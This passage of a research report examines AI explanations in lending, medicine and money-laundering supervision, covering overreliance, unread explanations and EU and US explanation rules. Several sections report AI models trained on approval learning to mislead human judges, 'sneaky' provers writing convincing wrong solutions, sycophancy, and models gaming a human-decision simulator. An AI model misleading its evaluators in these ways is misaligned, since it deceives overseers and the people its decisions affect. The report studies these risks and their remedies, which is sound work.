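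In their experiments, this approach led to more accurate decisions and less reliance on the AI than a recommendation did. It also slightly increased underreliance, because people who must reach their own conclusion sometimes miss a correct one the AI had reached.

In Benk and Miller's word-theme experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than those who saw only a recommendation, and they took longer (48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9). But they required about as much evidence before answering yes as people without AI, while people who saw a recommendation required less. Tools for exploring other interpretations did not prevent this effect if the recommendation was still on the screen. An investigator who wants to avoid accusing innocent people may therefore need a system that doesn't show a recommendation.

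### Why explanations often go unread

All these designs assume that people will read what the AI gives them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) examined how long 283 people spent on the student task after seeing the AI's prediction. All had answered once before seeing it, and some appear to be the same participants as in the 2026 study. In 44.8% of cases, they made their final choice in less than five seconds. The researchers had also hidden an instruction in one explanation, telling readers to pick the wrong answer to show they were paying attention. Of the people who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed this hidden instruction.

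These figures don't show that people were careless. Some saw only coloured highlights, which take only a moment to read, and people who decided quickly were at least as accurate as those who took longer. The hidden instruction also appeared in the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed. People generally spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

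People save time by skipping explanations that support what they already believe, but they miss the mistakes they share with the AI. If a loan officer plans to refuse a good applicant and the model recommends the same, the officer is least likely to read the explanation that could show why both are wrong.

Reading for longer did not necessarily help either. People spent about four times as long on a text explanation as on a prediction alone, and the text made them much more likely to change their minds. After reading it, people with no experience of AI changed their minds in 77% of cases when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong.

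People may also avoid an explanation because of what it could reveal. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. About 80% chose to see the AI's risk prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation when they could, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

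Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager than others to see the prediction but more likely to avoid the explanation. In a version that drew attention to fairness, they skipped it about 10 percentage points more often than people whose pay did not depend on the outcome. The gap almost disappeared when the explanations contained arbitrary details instead of race and gender, so saving effort can't be the main reason. Participants who learned that the AI had penalised women or non-white borrowers were more likely to override its profitable recommendation, while those who skipped the explanation could keep their bonus without feeling guilty.

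A second experiment found a more innocent reason for neglecting explanations, which is that people can fail to see when one would be useful. An AI rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said what they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because if the gap had caused the rating, they now knew that the rating was misleading. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers guided them through the reasoning. Loan officers who know something about an applicant may likewise think they no longer need the explanation, even though they could use it to check whether the AI had misread that fact.

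### Where the extra effort pays

The case for slowing people down is strongest when they can see or know something the AI missed, when a mistake would be serious, and when they make few enough decisions to spend time on each. Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) names medicine, law and critical infrastructure as suitable fields. A doctor with an unusual case or a loan officer with a large, borderline application would meet these conditions.

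Routine work usually doesn't justify making people think before they see the AI's answer. Benk and Miller's participants needed an extra 20 seconds per decision, which would add more than half an hour to a day of 100 decisions. If the AI is much more accurate than the person using it, a design that makes that person resist its advice will cause more errors than it prevents. A pause does little for someone who lacks the knowledge to judge the case, so a bank or hospital would do better to pass doubtful cases to someone who has that knowledge.

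Employers could reserve the slower designs for cases in which the AI is unsure, as Spillner and colleagues also suggest. Since people hardly examine cases in which the AI agrees with them, some of these should go to a second person who has seen neither the AI's answer nor the first person's. A pause won't be enough for loan officers whose bonus depends on repayment, because they may still choose not to look at the explanations. A lender that wants to find discrimination should give the explanations to someone whose pay does not depend on the loan.

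## What happens when explanations are optimised to convince?

When developers train a model on people's approval, its explanations can become more convincing without becoming more useful. Researchers don't know how often this also makes wrong answers harder to spot, because the best-known experiment had serious flaws. Developers can instead reward explanations that a weaker model can check, or explanations that lead people to the right decision. Both approaches have had good results, but only on tasks where the researchers already knew the right answers.

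### Why approval rewards sounding right

Many developers train language models using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they think is better, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose answers because they sound impressive, the reward model will give those answers high scores.

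Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan, and raters compare two explanations. One reads: "Taken as a whole, the applicant's finances show a clear pattern of strain, and responsible lending points firmly towards refusal." The other reads: "Debt payments take £900 of a £2,000 monthly income, or 45%, and the limit is 40%. I couldn't confirm whether the car loan, which accounts for £200 of those payments, has ended. If it has, the share is 35%."

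A hurried rater may well prefer the first explanation because it is smooth and confident. But it gives a loan officer nothing to check, while the second could lead her to overturn the refusal after one phone call. If raters often choose this way, training will produce more explanations like the first.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's training data in which raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

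A simple formula shows how strong the incentive can be:

*approval = a × h + (1 − a) × f*

Here *a* is the share of answers that are right, *h* is the share of right answers that raters approve, and *f* is the share of wrong answers they approve. If these are 50%, 70% and 40%, overall approval is 55%. Making wrong answers more convincing, so that *f* rises to 65%, lifts approval to 67.5%. To reach the same approval through accuracy alone, the model would have to get 92% of its answers right.

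### The 2024 experiment and its flaws

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They rewarded the answers using models of human judgement, and the programs for passing the two easiest tests, which resembled the way people checked code. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 student programmers had ten minutes to judge each program.

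Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their work more often and accepted many more of their errors.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
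| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the story model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the students' own tests. In one case, its program passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The program it wrote before training passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easier to find.

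Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code had cut the stories so short that, in about 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The reward models never received the stories. The language model could therefore rarely learn to answer correctly, and the reward could only favour arguments that sounded good.

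When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason in steps, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. They corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not show the new arguments to people, so they can't say whether readers would still have accepted more wrong answers. They accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this incentive has caused problems in products trained on users' feedback.

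The 2024 results are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, but better evidence of what approval can reward when neither the model nor the judge has the information needed to be right. A bank would create similar conditions if it asked staff to rate explanations of loan decisions without seeing the applicants' files.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a test on a newer model, Qwen 3.6. People decided whether short online posts came from a person or an AI, with hints about what to look for. The researchers collected 18,891 choices between pairs of hints and trained Qwen to write the kind that people preferred.

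Participants preferred the trained hints to untrained ones 62.2% of the time. But people who used the trained hints classified only 54.3% of posts correctly, compared with about 50% for people without hints. On AI-written posts, both groups were right 45% of the time. Training for approval made the hints more popular, but they were neither clearly harmful nor very useful.

The preference data help explain this. Participants sometimes chose between two hints about an AI-written post, one suggesting an AI author and the other a human author. They chose the hint that pointed to the right answer 50.8% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. When one hint was more than 50 words longer than the other, they chose the longer one 58.7% of the time, so a model trained on these choices learns to favour length more than accuracy.

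### Persuasive wording and false claims

Other researchers have directly asked models for persuasive explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain amount. Each made 20 decisions with GPT-4o's predictions. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

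Neutral explanations increased reliance most, and only their increase over the prediction alone was clearly statistically significant. Reliance declined when the wording became extreme, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. An exploratory analysis suggested that explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones. Similarly, written reasons in the MIT Solve experiment increased compliance without improving decisions.

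About 30% of people who saw only the prediction or a neutral explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% of those who saw either kind of persuasive explanation. That difference could be due to chance. It matters more to an overseer that plain, sober text was at least as influential as a sales pitch, so banning exaggerated language would not remove the problem.

Explanations can help people follow correct advice without clearly making them worse at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that people overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop small enough to be chance.

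The risk is greater when the goal is to defend something false, because the explanation can include whatever would be most convincing and isn't limited to the available facts. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) tested the claim in its title with news headlines and trivia. It found that the claim held and that such systems can also strengthen belief in misinformation. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found that more than 200 participants reported nearly the same trust in explanations of wrong answers as in explanations of right ones.

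### Training answers to be checkable

One remedy is to reward a model for answers that a weaker model can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with primary-school maths problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a model with about a thousandth of its computing power, the verifier, judged them. Training went in rounds:

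1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The prover wrote solutions in two roles. In the helpful role, it earned reward for right solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned reward for wrong solutions that did so.
3. The prover's new solutions went into the verifier's next round of training, so tricks that had worked once became less likely to work again.

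OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The father is therefore 45. An early sneaky solution gave 5 × 9 as 36. A later one gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5, or 15, and her father's as 75. The later solution's arithmetic is correct, so a reader has to return to the question to find the mistake.

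The researchers also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When training had rewarded only right answers, people made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from a less heavily trained model. When training had also rewarded checkability, people judged the helpful solutions about as well as those from before training. But the model's accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with training for right answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

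They also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the prover's answer was right. They found no significant change in how well people judged the solutions, although that pilot study had design flaws. This suggests that adding a verifier may not be enough if the reward doesn't depend on correctness.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the legibility tax by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. In their test, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original method. They used small, older models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

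An explanation can be checkable without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Kim and Lee call a rewritten solution faithful if it keeps the same final answer, which is a much weaker requirement than stating what produced that answer. The difference hardly matters in maths, where a valid proof establishes the answer however the model found it. But a refused loan applicant needs the real reason for the decision.

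### Training explanations on the decisions people make

Shu and colleagues tested another remedy, which is to reward explanations that lead people to the right decision. They began with 2,260 human-written Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release. GPT-5.4 summarised each post and wrote a new one of similar length from the summary, which made 4,520 texts. The researchers used 60% of these texts to study human decisions, 25% to train the explanation writer and 15% for the final trial.

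Asking people to judge every explanation during training would have been too slow, so the researchers built a simulator of human decisions. They first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who saw texts with hints from several language models and were right only 51.3% of the time. The simulator learned to predict how likely a person was to answer "human" or "AI" when shown a given text and its hints. Given two sets of hints for a new text, it identified the more helpful set 64.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

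Qwen then wrote eight sets of hints for each text, and each set earned this reward:

*reward = log (predicted chance that a reader gives the right answer)*

The reward uses the logarithm of the reader's chance of being right, so training concentrates on the most misleading hints. Raising that chance from 10% to 20% adds about 0.69 to the reward, while raising it from 60% to 70% adds only 0.15. Small penalties discouraged long outputs and large departures from Qwen's original style.

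The final trial randomly assigned 1,277 people to seven groups. Together they made 14,789 decisions about 678 new texts. The table shows how often people were right with hints from each of the four trained models.

| What training rewarded | All texts | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions by simulated people | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Right decisions by a simulator trained on an AI's choices | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
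| The model's own right answers | 54.7% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| People's preferences | 54.3% | 63.0% | 45.0% |

After statistical adjustment, the best group scored 63.8% and the next best 55.2%. The poor result in the second row shows why real human data mattered. The AI that stood in for people was right 76.4% of the time with the original hints, so its choices were a bad guide to what would help someone whose accuracy was close to chance. The method also worked on a second task, identifying US politicians' parties from their speeches. People scored 61.7% with the trained hints and 50.7% without hints.

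Much of the gain probably came from hints that suggested the correct answer more often. For AI-written texts, 81.4% of the new hints described features that people associate with AI, compared with less than 40% under every other method. Readers who followed the hints would therefore do better without becoming better judges. A version of Qwen trained to give its own verdict was right 85.6% of the time, so people might have scored higher still if they had seen and accepted that verdict. Shu and colleagues didn't show it to any group because they wanted to avoid anchoring readers to the AI's answer.

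A model can also learn to score well on a simulator without helping people as much as the simulator predicts. With hints from a model trained this way, the simulator predicted that people would be right 71.2% of the time, but the actual figure was 63.7%. It did not overestimate people's accuracy with the other three kinds of hint. The remaining gain is large, although the researchers did not run all seven groups over the same period, and the unpaid volunteers could leave whenever they liked.

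The method requires known right answers, which many decisions lack. A bank eventually learns whether its borrowers repay, but it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### Choosing the explanation that flatters the firm

A firm can mislead people with accurate explanations. In Shu and colleagues' experiment, one AI-written post described its author as "pumped but pretty nervous". A hint could call this phrase a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests an AI wrote it, or informal emotional language, which suggests a person did. Both descriptions are accurate, so whoever picks the hint can influence whether the reader thinks an AI wrote the post.

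A lender has similar choices. Suppose a refused applicant would have been approved with £200 less in monthly debt payments, or with the same finances and a different college. Both counterfactuals are true, but a lender worried about discrimination claims will prefer to mention the debt. It could also try several explanation methods and keep the most convenient result. If each of ten valid explanations had an independent 20% chance of omitting the college, the chance of at least one omitting it would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

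Software could select explanations automatically. Shu and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers used models of human behaviour to choose or alter explanations and so steer people towards a particular decision. A firm could take a simulator like theirs and change the reward from "gives the right answer" to "accepts the refusal".

One letter can't reveal this, much as an agent's final report can't reveal what it omits. A reader would need to ask for more:

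| Request | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The explanation method, and when the firm chose it | Whether the firm picked a method after seeing its results |
| Every explanation generated for the case | Reasons that the firm left out of the letter |
| Other single changes that would have led to approval | An awkward factor, such as the college |
| The goal used to train or select explanations | Whether the firm rewarded acceptance or right decisions |
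| Results of tests with wrong decisions | Whether the explanations help people notice errors |

Readers should also ask for the underlying evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the evidence in their decisions tended to report relying less on the AI, while those who used the AI's explanations tended to report relying on it more. The relationships were weak, and sceptical people may be more inclined to look at evidence in the first place.

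An applicant has little power to insist on any of this, and the lender could answer selectively again. An auditor with access to the model and many refusal letters could run a stronger test. Suppose the auditor reruns 1,000 refused applications, changing only the college, and 150 are approved. If none of the 1,000 letters mentions the college, the auditor has good reason to ask how the lender chose its explanations. The lender may have an innocent answer, such as a fixed policy of naming only the two largest factors. The auditor can check this by applying that policy to the same 150 cases.

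## What do the law and its supervisors require an explanation to show?

EU and US laws entitle people to reasons for some decisions that firms make with AI's help, but none of the main rules expressly requires anyone to test whether readers understand those reasons. Financial supervisors ask for much more than a customer would, because even an accurate explanation of one decision can't show that the whole system works.

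### The main legal duties

The table shows five rules as they stood in December 2026. The dates are those for credit scoring.

| Rule | Who receives the information | What they must receive | Required form | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Instructions, including the system's accuracy, limits and risks | Concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible | December 2027 |
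| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The overseer | A system they can understand, override and stop | None prescribed | December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Clear and meaningful | August 2026, with some doubt |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | The person affected | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | Concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible | May 2018 |
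| US Regulation B | The refused credit applicant | The principal reasons, at once or on request | Specific | Long in force |

### Instructions for users and overseers

The AI Act calls a company that develops a system its "provider" and an organisation that uses it a "deployer". The Act's strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include those that score people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Article 13* text requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

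Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to state the system's accuracy, how it was measured, and any known circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover the system's performance for particular groups. A bank that buys a credit model might learn that it is less accurate for self-employed applicants, so loan officers would know when to be careful. Article 13 doesn't prescribe a particular kind of explanation, such as feature importance or a counterfactual.

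Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' abilities and limits, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much.

The Act therefore addresses overreliance, but making overseers aware of it is a weak remedy. The FCA warned participants in its credit card experiment that the lender's algorithm could make errors, and many still accepted bad refusals. A provider might argue that a warning in the manual is enough. The duty to let overseers interpret output "correctly" is more promising, because a provider could hardly show that it had met this duty without testing the display on real overseers. But Article 14 does not explicitly require such a test.

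EU lawmakers have since relaxed a related duty. The AI Act originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support their staff's learning, and they need not guarantee any specific level of knowledge.

The same amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed Articles 13 and 14. They will now apply to credit scoring from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028. Lawmakers said they postponed the articles mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late.

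Older systems may be exempt for much longer. The Act covers a high-risk system that was in use before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that introduces a credit model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could keep using it without meeting these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

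### Reasons for the person affected

Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most kinds of high-risk system. A person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* text. The article sets no deadline or format. The Act's recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret it. One recital, reproduced by Springlex, adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

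The amending law leaves it unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in another chapter, so it kept its original date of August 2, 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in Chapter III and don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A refused applicant could argue that the right already exists, and the bank could reply that no system yet counts as high-risk. The exemption for older systems also appears to apply to Article 86, because it limits the whole Act.

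The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, already gives people a similar right when a decision about them is fully automated. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the explanation, so an applicant refused a loan by software alone would normally use the GDPR. If a loan officer refuses the loan after reading a model's recommendation, the applicant may need Article 86. The boundary isn't sharp, because the EU's Court of Justice has treated a credit agency's score as itself an automated decision when the lender relies on it heavily. According to an opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect, partly because the older right overshadows it.

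The court explained what the GDPR requires in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of European consumer groups, summarises the facts. A woman applied for a phone contract, and an algorithm rated her financially unreliable. She asked for an explanation, but the company refused, arguing in part that it would reveal trade secrets.

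The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that had "actually" produced her result, in a form she could understand. In this report's terms, the explanation has to be both faithful and intelligible. A mathematical formula would fail because few applicants could understand it, and a convincing story that didn't match the real calculation would fail too. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual is more useful for applying again than for contesting the decision.

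A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The authority or court may therefore receive a fuller explanation than the applicant.

BEUC wants explanations under Article 86 to also help consumers identify breaches of the Act, such as ineffective human oversight, biased data or poor validation. It argues that a right to complain is little use to someone who can't tell whether a firm has broken the law. The objection is reasonable, but a letter explaining one decision can't cover everything on BEUC's list unless it also includes compliance results.

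BEUC's proposed procedure is more realistic. The consumer would ask for an explanation and, if the explanation suggested a breach, complain to the national authority that enforces the Act. The explanation would only have to give grounds for suspicion, and the authority could investigate the system. This depends on having an authority to complain to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in summer 2026 that only a few countries, including Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point.

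The GDPR right may change too. The Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, and White & Case reported in summer 2026 that the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating them.

US credit law is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days to notify a refused applicant. The notice must either state the principal reasons or say the applicant can ask for them. The lender can't just cite its internal policy or say the applicant's score was too low. The reasons must also describe factors the lender actually considered, so choosing a substitute reason from a drop-down menu, as Earnest's employees allegedly did, would break the rule.

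Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" can be enough. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A notice can therefore be accurate and short but leave the applicant unsure whether another six months in the job would have changed the decision.

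### Why one good explanation can't vouch for a system

Supervisors read explanations for a different purpose. *AI is Entering Regulated Territory* (Bertrand, Eagan and colleagues, 2024) examines the supervisors who check banks' efforts against money laundering. Banks must monitor their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones, and many now use AI to find them. The paper identifies seven needs that supervisors have when a bank must justify its model. The researchers derived these from scenario-based workshops with 13 supervisors and six banking professionals, a study of how supervisors audit banks, and an analysis of which legal requirements conflict with opaque AI.

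Bertrand and colleagues discuss explanations as evidence that a bank can use to justify its model, meaning to argue that the model satisfies the bank's legal duties. Suppose a bank says that its model checks for laundering through newly opened accounts, and shows the supervisor an alert with an explanation that the account's age raised the risk score. If the explanation is faithful, the supervisor learns that the model can use the account's age. She doesn't learn whether it does so consistently, or how much laundering it misses.

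Missed cases are a particular problem because they produce no alert to explain. If the model checks 100,000 transactions, of which 200 involve laundering, and raises 500 alerts, of which 120 are correct, it misses 80 laundering transactions.

| | Laundering | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, with an explanation | 120 | 380 | 500 |
| No alert, no explanation | 80 | 99,420 | 99,500 |
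| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Even if the investigators found all 500 explanations accurate and useful, a supervisor who read every one couldn't tell that the model had missed 40% of the laundering. Checking a random 1,000 of the transactions without alerts would hardly help, because such a sample would contain fewer than one missed case on average, and 45% of samples would contain none.

The bank could instead run the model on past cases that investigators have confirmed and report how many it catches. This is a compliance result, but the model may do worse on new methods of laundering, because the confirmed cases include only what somebody has already managed to detect. Explanations can show whether the model relies on general signs of laundering or on details peculiar to the old cases, so the supervisor needs both kinds of evidence.

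Conversely, the test that reassures a supervisor does little for a customer. A customer whose account the bank has frozen needs to know which payment looked suspicious, so that they can show where the money came from. Hearing that the model catches 60% of laundering doesn't help them do that. *Quel degré de contrôle* (Bertrand, 2023) accordingly presents separate studies of the two audiences, one of customers of an automated adviser on life insurance and the other of regulators and internal auditors of anti-money-laundering models.

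### What Dutch banks and supervisors disagree about

*Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* draws on 13 interviews with 21 employees of three Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. De Nederlandsche Bank's *Perspectives on Explainable AI in The Financial Sector* covers the same project and identifies the authorities as the central bank itself and the Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM). The interviewers listed ten kinds of information and asked which a supervisor needs.

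The supervisors wanted all ten kinds of information for each of three uses: consumer credit, anti-money laundering and credit risk, which includes the models that determine how much capital a bank must hold. Banks gave five sets of answers, two each on consumer credit and anti-money laundering and one on credit risk. The table shows in how many of the five sets banks considered each kind of information relevant to supervisors.

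| Information | Banks' answers, out of five |
|---|---|
| Rules and principles behind the design | 5 |
| Process of designing, developing and testing the system | 5 |
| Data and features behind a particular outcome | 4 |
| Data for training and testing | 4 |
| How the people who explain the system learn to do so | 4 |
| Who is accountable for the system | 4 |
| Performance and accuracy | 3 |
| How the bank handles feedback | 3 |
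| Reasons for a particular outcome | 2 |
| Who took part in designing and introducing the system | 1, and 1 in part |

Everyone agreed that supervisors need to know how a bank designed and tested its system. Banks were least convinced that supervisors need the reasons for particular outcomes and the names of the people involved. Surprisingly, two of the five answers left out accuracy, without which a supervisor can't say much about whether a model works.

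The researchers conclude that supervisors want explanations to cover more than banks expect. Their figures show that banks also disagreed with one another. On consumer credit, one bank chose six of the ten kinds of information and the other chose all ten. On money laundering, one chose four, and the other chose nine and partly agreed with the tenth. The only bank that answered on credit risk chose six. With so few answers, the study can show that some bankers and supervisors disagree, but not that the two groups generally do.

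Some of the disagreement may be about what "explainability" means. De Nederlandsche Bank's report says it was unclear whether some of the supervisors' requests concerned explainability or were ordinary questions they would ask about any system. The researchers suggest separating "AI model explainability", which covers how inputs lead to outputs, from "AI system explainability", which also covers the surrounding process, such as who is responsible for data quality. They add that the bank employees may have known less about the law. Supervisors may also have asked for everything because they found it hard to turn general laws into precise requirements for new technology.

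In practice, supervisors required different things for different uses. In consumer credit, the AFM checks compliance with Dutch lending standards, which limit how much a person can borrow given their finances. Lenders must always follow these standards, whatever an AI recommends, and for most refused applicants the explanation is the standard itself.

Explanations are less useful for supervising approved loans than refused ones. One supervisor noted that a bank could use AI to find profitable customers whom its older system would have refused. A loan to such a customer could meet the lending standards and still be bad for the borrower. Few people ask why they got a loan, so a system that gives explanations only to those who complain would rarely expose the problem. A supervisor would have to examine the approvals together and see how those borrowers fared.

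The rules for credit risk were the strictest. Banks had to be able to trace and replicate a model's results, and to run a new model alongside the existing one for at least three years before approval. The first bank to introduce a new AI method could expect to wait at least a year and a half for permission. As a result, banks mostly used simple statistical models, which they could explain without special methods.

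The rules for detecting money laundering were less restrictive about complex AI. One authority accepted any kind of model that a bank could properly explain to the authority and to the bank's own staff. It judged each case separately and had no fixed definition of a sufficient explanation. In its view, a bank that can't explain its model may have lost control of part of its business.

Staff who are given explanations of a model don't necessarily check it. At one bank, analysts received the main features behind each suspicious case and used them to investigate customers. They generally didn't assess the model's quality, which was a separate team's job. Another bank kept the details of its mortgage model from the employees who used its traffic-light ratings, because it feared they would game the system. A supervisor who asked those employees how the model worked would learn little, even if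 the bank had documented it well.

Case-by-case judgement suits a varied field, but it leaves banks unsure what supervisors will accept. The researchers describe a deadlock in which banks avoid complex models because of this uncertainty, while supervisors wait to see models in use before deciding. Participants proposed that the two sides talk more while banks are still developing their models.

### When nobody can fully explain the model

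The Dutch interviews took place when most banks still used simple models for lending. *Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) describes how supervision has become harder since. A traditional credit scorecard was a short, fixed list of weighted factors. An official could read it, ask the bank why it included each factor, and trace the answer to the bank's documents. Many AI models, by contrast, belong to outside suppliers, change continuously and behave probabilistically.

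Each of these differences limits what an explanation can prove. A bank that rents a model may have to pass on its supplier's explanation without being able to check it. An explanation from March may not describe the model the bank used in June. And if the same application can produce different answers, an official can't tell from an explanation of one answer how often the others occur.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed how financial authorities address the explainability of AI models. International standards for managing model risk are mostly general, and only a few national authorities have issued specific guidance. Much of that guidance covers explainability only implicitly, by requiring banks to document, validate and independently review their models. Banks would find these requirements hard to meet with complex AI, and harder still when the models come from outside suppliers.

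They suggest that authorities might accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank has adequate safeguards. If a model helps determine how much capital a bank must hold, an authority could restrict the model to certain kinds of risk or impose an *output floor*, a minimum that applies whatever the model calculates. If the floor were £80 million and the model calculated £60 million, the bank would still have to hold £80 million. The floor limits the damage from unnoticed errors even if nobody understands the model.

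The case for this trade-off is that refusing complex models also has drawbacks. The Dutch banks that added AI to their older systems reported fewer loan defaults in one case and better detection of suspicious transactions in another. But an authority can make the trade only if it has good evidence of performance. Such evidence is easier to get for defaults, which eventually become visible, than for laundering, much of which is never detected. An authority can also set a floor for capital, but there is no obvious equivalent for individual rights that would protect an applicant whom a model has wrongly refused.

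Supervisors can also ask for access to the system itself, which lets an official change one fact in an application and see whether the result changes as the explanation implies. Under the 2026 amendments, the European Union's AI Office, a body within the Commission, can order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. This power covers systems the office directly supervises, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can appoint independent experts and fine companies for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

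The amendments also help bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities. When these bodies need documents about an AI system, they can obtain them through the national authority "in accessible language and machine-readable format". An official can read the plain text to understand what the company claims, and use software on the machine-readable data to check the claim across thousands of cases.

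### Would officials catch a fault?

The Dutch and French studies recorded what supervisors said they need, but didn't test whether supervisors who received that information would notice a faulty model. In other studies, the explanations people liked often did little to help them find errors, so we shouldn't assume that meeting all ten Dutch requirements would improve supervision. However, supervisors have advantages over the participants in most experiments because they have training and more time, can demand further evidence, and don't have to decide from one screen.

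Pérez-Cruz and colleagues urge authorities to train staff to evaluate AI models. The benefit could be large, because officials who are better at recognising faults need less work to find them. Suppose 2% of a bank's refusal letters give a false reason. An official who picks letters at random and recognises every false reason must read about 150 to have a 95% chance of finding one. If she recognises only half, she must read about 300. If the letters look plausible and she can't compare them with the model, she may never find one.

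Researchers could measure this ability by giving supervisors realistic files from an imaginary bank. Some files would be sound, and others would have planted faults, such as tests that leave out a group of customers or explanations that describe an earlier version of the bank's model. The supervisors would decide whether to approve the model, reject it or ask for specific further evidence. Without the sound files, a supervisor who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

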